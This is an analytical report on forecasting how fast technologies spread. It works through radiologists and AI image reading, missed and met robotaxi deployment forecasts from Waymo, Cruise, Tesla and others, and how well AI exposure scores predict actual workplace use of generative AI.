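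The date a technology reaches a country is also a poor guide to how much the country will use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, separate the two by assuming that a technology's adoption curve has the same shape in every country. A later start moves the curve to the right, and lighter use moves it down. Their later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how much they eventually used each technology grew. A forecast that use would even out because technologies were reaching poor countries sooner would therefore have been wrong. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies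 and finds that developing economies use them about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic S-curve once one measures how much each adopter uses them. They also found that the ranking of countries by adoption is very similar from one technology to the next, a regularity that forecasters can use.

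*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap probably reflects how much the answers depend on whether one asks about tasks or occupations. The people who ran the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption in both questions, so the gap is not a forecast of deployment delay, although the paper describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

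### AI compared with the PC and the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as a precedent in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy even if the models improve quickly, because workers have to change their habits and firms have to change their procedures. Where errors are dangerous, they expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further. They also think there are limits on how fast AI can learn such work, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down and societies won't allow unlimited experiments on patients or with economic policy.

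The best-known evidence against slow diffusion comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. About 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Personal computers reached only 20% three years after IBM launched its PC, and the internet reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

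Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this comparison ignores hours of use and price. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the early 1980s, and someone who bought one probably meant to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They suggest that by some measures generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, but they don't have matching figures on how many hours early PC owners spent at their machines, so this remains only a possibility. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Bick and his co-authors count from the first mass-market product, while Comin and Hobijn count from the invention, which would add years to the count for both the PC and the chatbot.

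Critics also point out that generative AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, so its users can skip most of the wait that factories faced for generators, wiring and eventually a whole utility industry. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from using it. The history of electrification supports both sides. Motors that fitted a factory's existing shafts were easy to adopt, but for the same reason they changed little. The Taftville mill's weaving rooms stayed much the same, as does an office when a worker pastes a draft into a chatbot.

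The argument that capable AI might remove the obstacles to its own adoption is the hardest to test against history, because no motor could redesign a factory. Suppliers tried something similar with human labour. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, but unit drive still took more than a decade to become the usual form. An AI system could do that kind of work far more cheaply, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, or by drafting new procedures and training the staff in them. The argument is therefore fairly convincing where skilled labour is scarce, but much less so where somebody has to give permission, such as a medical regulator or a manager who is liable for mistakes. A firm would also have to trust the system with its reorganisation before the system could speed it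 up, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trust to come slowly.

Their distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it fits the factories well, but AI's early effects could be larger. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little because power was a small part of the cost of production. Even free fuel would have saved a factory only about 3%. AI saves labour, which is around 60% of costs across the economy. In 2025, AI assisted 5.7% of American work hours. If it cut that time by a quarter, it would save 1.4% of labour and a little under 1% of total costs, about as much as group drive saved at best. But AI's share of work hours can keep rising. At 40% of hours, with the same saving on each, firms would save about 6% of their costs before redesigning any jobs.

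## Radiology: better image reading and more radiologists

Saving labour on one task doesn't always reduce the number of people in a job, and radiology is the best-known example. Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." The New Republic quotes his reason, that it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples.

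Hinton gave a timeline of five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. A forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, slightly paraphrases him as saying that it "might be ten years". The ten-year deadline fell in late 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice about training. The forecast is easiest to judge in three parts:

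- AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. This is a forecast of capability.
- AI would then do the reading. This is a forecast of deployment. The famous quotation only implies it, but in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton described his forecast in these terms.
- Hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists.

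### How well AI reads images

Hinton's forecast about capability soon proved right on a narrow test. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But a radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan, and most of the models Mousa describes look for one condition in one type of image. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. These limits remained in 2025, when Mousa was writing, so for radiology as a whole Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong about both capability and jobs.

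The evidence for AI is strongest in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

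| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI did not raise that rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that test. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, the news site ecancer reported in January 2026. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the saving could not have exceeded half.

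This is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader in most cases, but weaker evidence for Hinton's claim, because the trial never tested AI alone.

Computer-aided detection, an earlier and cruder kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, also did well in controlled studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying radiologists extra to use it in 2001, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But Mousa cites a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018. A forecaster who believed the controlled studies would have been right that radiologists would adopt the software but wrong about its benefit. The Swedish trial deserves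 more trust because it randomised women in ordinary screening and counted the cancers that the radiologists missed.

### Radiologist numbers and AI use

The American figures below on radiologists and training positions come from a Yale study summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The pay figures come from Mousa and Quiroz-Gutierrez, and the device counts come from Lee and Youn's *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

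| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training positions in radiology | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| Average pay, not adjusted for inflation | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
| Radiology entries on the FDA's list of AI devices | 15 (2015) | about 1,200 (September 2026) |

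Other counts of radiologists give different growth rates. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed puts the growth at about 10% over the last ten years, while the American College of Radiology reports 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The number of radiologists rose in every count, but the number of radiologists per person has hardly changed.

Employers want more radiologists than they can find. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. The staffing firm Medicus cites a median of 188 days to fill a post. It also cites a federal projection that the country will be short of 2,450 full-time radiologists in 2027, about 6% of the workforce.

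The growth of the FDA's list is a poor measure of how much radiologists use AI. Lee and Youn warn that authorised products are not necessarily adopted, and the list counts a new version of an old product as a separate entry if it needed a new authorisation. Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and a 2026 opinion piece, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, still puts the figure at roughly half. Radiologists use it to decide which scans to read first, to sharpen images and to help summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

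A hospital can use AI heavily and still expand its radiology staff. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. A leading hospital might have grown that much without AI, so the growth doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

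### From reading scans to replacing radiologists

Radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, which found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. The study is old, and one of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read. The difference between doing a task and doing a whole job also affects exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do.

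For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do and concluded that people would keep five roles with medical images in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles. Their forecast, which required only a description of the job, has held up much better than Hinton's.

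The 36% figure also gives a rough idea of how much demand would have to grow to keep every radiologist busy. If AI cut reading time by 44%, the same proportion as the cut in workload in Sweden, each scan would take 16% less of a radiologist's time overall, and 19% more scans would make up the difference. If AI did all the reading, the number of scans would have to grow by 56%. For a radiologist who only reads scans, even the 44% cut would require 79% more. These estimates assume that radiologists' other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, which is doubtful for teaching.

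Increases of that size have happened before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General Hospital radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. But scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images were not the only cause of these increases.

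For AI, this effect on demand is still conjecture. Hinton says that cheaper reading is already leading to more scans, but Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that an ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also increased demand for healthcare generally. Extra scans also need technologists to take them, and the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than expected for a labour market of its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Cheaper reading probably affects demand least in organised breast screening, where women come when the programme invites them, so AI is more likely to reduce radiologists' work there than in emergency medicine.

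There is good evidence that models do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. In 2024, 38% of the AI models whose makers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Most of this evidence concerns models that look for a single finding, and newer systems that draft whole reports may generalise better. The FDA gave two of them a "breakthrough" designation in 2026 (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026; *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, press release, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the companies to sell the products.

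An accurate model can also make the doctor who uses it slower or less accurate. In a 2004 study, breast specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without them found 68%. Many of the specialists who saw prompts seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check every false alarm.

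Removing the doctor would solve both problems, but regulators ask for more evidence before they allow it. The FDA wants the maker of an autonomous tool to show that the tool will reject any scan it cannot read reliably. In 2018 the agency authorised one such tool, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, but only in adults not already diagnosed with that damage. Mousa says a company also needs new approval whenever it retrains a model. A framework the FDA introduced in 2024 should make such updates easier, although Lee and Youn say nobody has yet measured its effect on authorisations.

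Payment rules are the clearest obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that income, however accurate the AI was. The effect of liability is less certain. Mousa quotes malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone, but there are too few autonomous products to tell how many hospitals would buy them if insurers changed their terms. The maker of IDx-DR agrees to cover a clinic's losses from the software's mistakes, which suggests that companies can address the liability problem for a narrow tool.

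These protections also make radiology a weaker guide to what will happen in other jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate and they are thriving, so he is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. But most occupations have no rule that a licensed person must sign off the work before anyone gets paid. If that rule explains much of radiologists' success, their success is weak evidence that software developers will keep their jobs.

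### Whether the forecast was early or wrong

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Prospect says that he rescinded the forecast, which goes further than what he said. In June 2026 he called it a bad prediction and said he had been "way early". He had underestimated the demand for scans, and had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but when asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know.

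The forecast about image reading may only have been early, but the advice to stop training radiologists was still wrong. If American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the country would by now be missing at least five years of graduates. That is roughly 6,000 radiologists, or about 15% of a workforce that is already too small.

In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. This is the best recent support for Hinton's prediction. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could in principle take over a large share of the reading. However, the main study behind the clearance tested AI as an aid to radiologists, who chose when to use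 it. National guidelines will decide whether screening programmes adopt the software, and Vara doesn't expect anyone to switch immediately. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI.

"Early" is hard to refute unless it comes with a date, and Hinton hasn't given a new one. Three kinds of data would test it:

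- A trial of AI alone against radiologists, on every scan that arrives at hospitals which supplied none of the training data, with long enough follow-up to count missed disease. This would settle the capability forecast.
- The share of scans that no radiologist reads, in countries where regulators allow this and insurers pay for it. If the share is still tiny five years after both conditions are met, the rules were not the main obstacle.
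- Radiologists' hours per scan and their total hours. If hours per scan fall and total hours hold steady, rising demand has protected the jobs. If both fall, and pay and vacancies fall with them, then Hinton was early about jobs too.

In a rival forecast, the American College of Radiology's research institute projects that the workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at recent rates and training positions stay the same. It expects imaging to grow by 17% (MRI) to 25% (CT), so each radiologist would handle about as many scans as now. *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, in Radiology Business, reports that some radiologists distrust any projection that far ahead because nobody knows how technology or the law will change. If AI comes to read nearly all scans, as Hinton expects, scans per radiologist should rise well above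 today's level long before 2055.

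## Driverless taxis: missed dates, then rapid growth

Developers of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, missed their predicted dates, as Hinton did, but the taxis eventually arrived. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

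### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

Companies made six of the forecasts in the table, and analysts made the other two. Boston Consulting Group's forecast appears in METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017). Automotive Fleet reported the other analyst forecast, by the research firm RethinkX.

| Made | Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
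| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo's public driverless service opened in October 2020 |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals will work in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in October 2022 |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all of them |
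| April 2017 | Boston Consulting Group | Shared self-driving electric cars could cover about 25% of American miles | 2030 | Far below 1% in 2026 |
| May 2017 | RethinkX | Self-driving cars will cover 95% of car miles | 2030 | Far below 1% in 2026 |
| Nov 2017 | General Motors | Its driverless taxis will operate in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 |
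| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars will join its fleet, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | Just over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Tesla's first taxi service opened in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Both forecasts for 2030 will almost certainly miss by a wide margin. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and its safety page gives 271.3 million through June, so its cars were covering about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was about 0.006%. Boston Consulting Group's forecast would require about 4,000 times as many miles as Waymo was covering.

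RethinkX also expected the number of passenger vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, according to Electric Cars Report (2017). It reasoned that once regulators approved driverless cars, ride-hailing companies would rush to buy them because they were cheaper to run.

### Why the companies missed their dates

Most of the company forecasts failed because the cars couldn't yet drive safely on their own. Permits were not the main obstacle, since by the spring of 2018, more than two years before Waymo opened its service, Arizona and California both had rules that allowed cars with nobody at the wheel. When General Motors (GM) gave up its 2019 date, Cruise said it needed to do more testing. Tesla launched its service five years after Musk's deadline and still had an employee in each taxi.

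A few perfect trips provide almost no evidence that a driverless car is safer than a human driver, but successful demonstrations had made the remaining work look small. In 2015 Google's car drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without such a crash before its developers could be 95% confident that it was safer than a human. For crashes with serious injuries, which are much rarer, the distance is about 14 million miles.

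Ford's failure had several causes. In 2020 it blamed the pandemic for a one-year delay. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the developer it co-owned, and its chief executive said then that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, a judgement about cost as well as technology.

Waymo's 2018 plan is the clearest example of a forecast that was wrong about deployment. Its cars could operate without drivers in one suburb by 2020, but the company still had to pay for vehicles, prepare each new city and win customers there. The World Economic Forum (2025) concluded that robotaxis had proved technically feasible, but that the high cost of developing software, setting up infrastructure and scaling was slowing their deployment. It expected large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

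The missed dates of the 2010s are therefore poor evidence that deployment is harder to predict than capability. Four of the six company forecasts (Google, Lyft, GM and Tesla) failed mainly because the technology was not capable enough. Lyft's and Tesla's forecasts would probably have failed even if the cars had worked, because there was too little time to deploy as many as the forecasts required.

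### Cruise's accident

Cruise recovered from its missed date. In August 2023 California allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless rides nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. GM ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the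 accident was not the only reason.

Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of Cruise's rides up to September 2023, but forecasters could have allowed for it because something similar had happened to Uber. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber suspended its tests for months and sold the division in 2020. Extending a growth curve leaves out the risk of such an accident. If an accident had a hypothetical 10% chance each year of ending a company's service, the company would have only a 53% chance of surviving six years.

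Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident, so a forecast for the whole industry would have held up much better than one for Cruise. The industry is now more vulnerable to a single company's failure because, as *Automated Ride Hailing* notes, one provider dominates American robotaxi services.

### Waymo's growth

The ride figures below come from Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, except for Fortune's figure in the last row.

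| Date | Rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | 13 to 15 |

Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September, and Herger (2026) counted 13 Waymo areas that day in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. By mid-November, Potter gave the number as 15 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, while Aguilar Prieto (2026) still gave 13 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

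Rides doubled in three months in 2024, but the latest doubling took about 19 months, or around 55% growth a year. Growth in California was similar. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

Growth also depends on the measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 18% more miles than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars out to prepare new areas, but says the data aren't enough to tell. This matters for forecasts because more cars won't produce many more rides if customers are the limit.

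### Crash rates and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and its human injury rate is partly an estimate. Waymo assumed that 32% of crashes are never reported to police and raised the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, which probably lowers their injury rate because there are no occupants to injure. But the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower, with no adjustment for unreported crashes, so neither problem can explain most of the difference.

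*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for a research institute funded by car insurers, also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Their rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). In San Francisco the difference was only 35% (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026), whereas Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

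Neither figure is strong evidence about freeway driving, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo began freeway rides in late 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It resumed them in late July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three cars entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

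Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on surface streets. Before it can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department has not set a date for Waymo's return.

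The ban changed a permit, but the reason for it was that the cars couldn't reliably stay out of closed lanes. This problem could not have shown up in Waymo's crash statistics, which don't count cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

### The panel's forecast for 2030

The median expert on LEAP, the panel whose work-hours forecast appeared earlier, predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The general public's median forecast was 12%.

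To go from 0.27% to 20% in six years, the share has to grow by a factor of 74, or about 2.05 each year. Waymo's weekly rides grew by a factor of about 3.3 in the 25 months from October 2024, or 78% a year. If the ride-hailing market stayed the same size and other driverless companies remained small, the share is now about 0.9%. The table starts from that estimate and gives the share four years later.

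| Yearly growth from late 2026 | Share of trips in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| 50%, California's recent rate | 4.6% |
| 73% | 8% |
| 78%, Waymo's average since October 2024 | 9% |
| 117% | 20% |

The 8% row matches a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 35,000 robotaxis on American roads in 2030. At the same number of rides per car, reaching the panel's 20% would take almost 90,000.

The panel's forecast now looks too high, because growth would have to more than double from its recent rate. It could still prove right, since Waymo has only just opened in many of its cities and a second large operator could appear. The slowdown so far is hard to explain by the usual flattening of an S-curve, because at a share of 0.9%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% has lost only about 1% of its initial growth rate. Something else must be holding growth back, such as the supply of cars, the pace of permits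 or limited demand in the cities Waymo already serves.

### What developers' announcements are worth

Developers know things that outsiders don't, including private test results, how many cars are on order and which cities they plan to launch in. They also benefit from sounding confident, because predicting an early launch attracts investors and engineers. Musk made his 2019 forecast at an event for investors, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion within weeks. SoftBank was more careful when it agreed in 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, making $1.35 billion of it conditional on Cruise's cars being ready for commercial use.

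Doubling the stated wait would have worked fairly well for Brin's and GM's forecasts, which eventually came true. Brin's five years became eight, and GM's two became about four and a half. Doubling Ford's five years gives 2026, but Ford gave up in 2022.

By 2020, people had good reason to distrust any new date for the first driverless service. Once Waymo was carrying passengers, though, its ride figures were better evidence of how fast it would grow than the earlier missed dates, because most of those had concerned whether the cars could work at all. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility forecast that driverless technology would not be in widespread use for another decade. That may still prove right, since robotaxis account for around 1% of ride-hailing, but Waymo's weekly rides have grown about fiftyfold since spring 2023.

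Waymo's forecasts have become more accurate since it started carrying the public. In May 2023, when it was giving about 10,000 rides a week, it expected to give ten times as many by the following summer, and it reached 100,000 in August 2024. In November 2025 it announced plans to open in Tampa, and it did so the next September. But its goal for the end of 2026 was a million rides a week, and in mid-November it was giving little more than half that many.

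## American workers and firms: predicted and actual AI use

Office workers could start using chatbots without waiting for a permit or a fleet of vehicles, so forecasts of AI use at work have depended less on when the technology would be ready than on who would choose to use it. One method is to judge which tasks AI could speed up and assume that workers will use it for them. Another is to ask firms what they plan to do. Researchers can now check both methods against American surveys.

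### How researchers score a job's exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built a widely used set of exposure scores. They started with O*NET, an American government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. There were three possible labels:

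- E1 if the model alone could do this, through a chat window;
- E2 if the model alone could not, but additional software running on it could;
- E0 if neither could.

Each occupation then gets three scores. The lowest, α (alpha), is the share of its tasks labeled E1. The middle score, β (beta), adds half the E2 share, because someone has to invest in the extra software. The highest, ζ (zeta), adds the full E2 share.

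Human annotators gave public relations specialists, for example, an α of 66.7% and a β of 80.6%. The difference of 13.9 points is half of the E2 share, so about 27.8% of the tasks were E2, and ζ was about 94.4%. An occupation with 18 tasks would get these scores if 12 were E1, five were E2 and one was E0.

By the middle score, about 80% of American workers had jobs in which AI could speed up at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19% had jobs in which it could speed up at least half. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the models, but they expected adoption to be fastest and highest where the gains were large. It is therefore fair to test whether their scores rank occupations correctly by adoption.

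The annotators knew more about language models than about most of the jobs. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tasks. Its labels correlated with the human ones at 0.65 for ζ but only 0.22 for α.

### Testing the scores against actual use

Bick and colleagues compared exposure scores with results from their online survey, which covers about 5,000 American adults under 65 in each round. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks. Workers marked which tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. The average worker did 4.7 of the ten tasks.

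Among public relations specialists, 80.4% used generative AI at work. This matches their β almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because β is a share of tasks rather than workers. An exposure score can't predict a level of use by itself, so Bick and colleagues tested how well the scores accounted for differences in use between occupations. They tested α, β, ζ and three older scores. Edward Felten's team had matched AI's abilities to the skills that each job requires, Michael Webb had compared job tasks with patents, and Erik Brynjolfsson's team had rated how well machine learning suited each job.

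| Exposure score | Variation between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Felten (2021) | 53% |
| ζ | 50% |
| β | 40% |
| Webb (2020) | 23% |
| α | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson (2018) | 1% |

The two best scores thus explain about half of the variation between occupations. A July 2026 abstract by Bick and colleagues describes this as half of the variation across workers, but in their September version, ζ explains only 8% of the variation between individual workers and Felten's score explains 9%. Even the exact rate of use in every occupation would explain only 18%, because most of the variation is between people with the same job.

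ζ did much better than α, which is surprising because ζ required a guess about software that companies might build later. One explanation is that companies have since built a lot of that software and the models have improved. Bad labels may also explain some of α's failure. Bick and colleagues used GPT-4's labels, which agreed poorly with people's for α and gave mathematicians an α of 100%.

The errors also follow a pattern. Bick and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the rate of use from ζ, and the occupations below are among those furthest from it.

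| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers used AI much less than their exposure suggested. Bick and colleagues think this may be because these workers handle confidential data, follow fixed procedures and have little incentive to experiment. People who decide for themselves how to work tended to use AI more than predicted. The result for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. The analysis included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so a list of extreme cases will include some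 flukes. The clerical result is more trustworthy because it appears in several similar jobs.

Adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had a usage rate above 20%, but only about 15% had one above 70%. No single task reached 70%. The task a worker was doing explained 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13%, but adding the worker's identity raised it to 44%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others who do the same work hardly use it.

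Bick and colleagues suspect that learning is part of the reason. Among current users, those who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. The researchers also estimate that when a worker becomes 10 percentage points more likely to use AI for their other tasks, they become 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task. If learning does play a part, use should deepen as people gain experience, but average weekly hours among people who use AI at work have been flat since November 2024. New users probably start with few hours and pull the average down, so the flat average doesn't rule out deeper use by experienced users.

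### Adding the cost of automation

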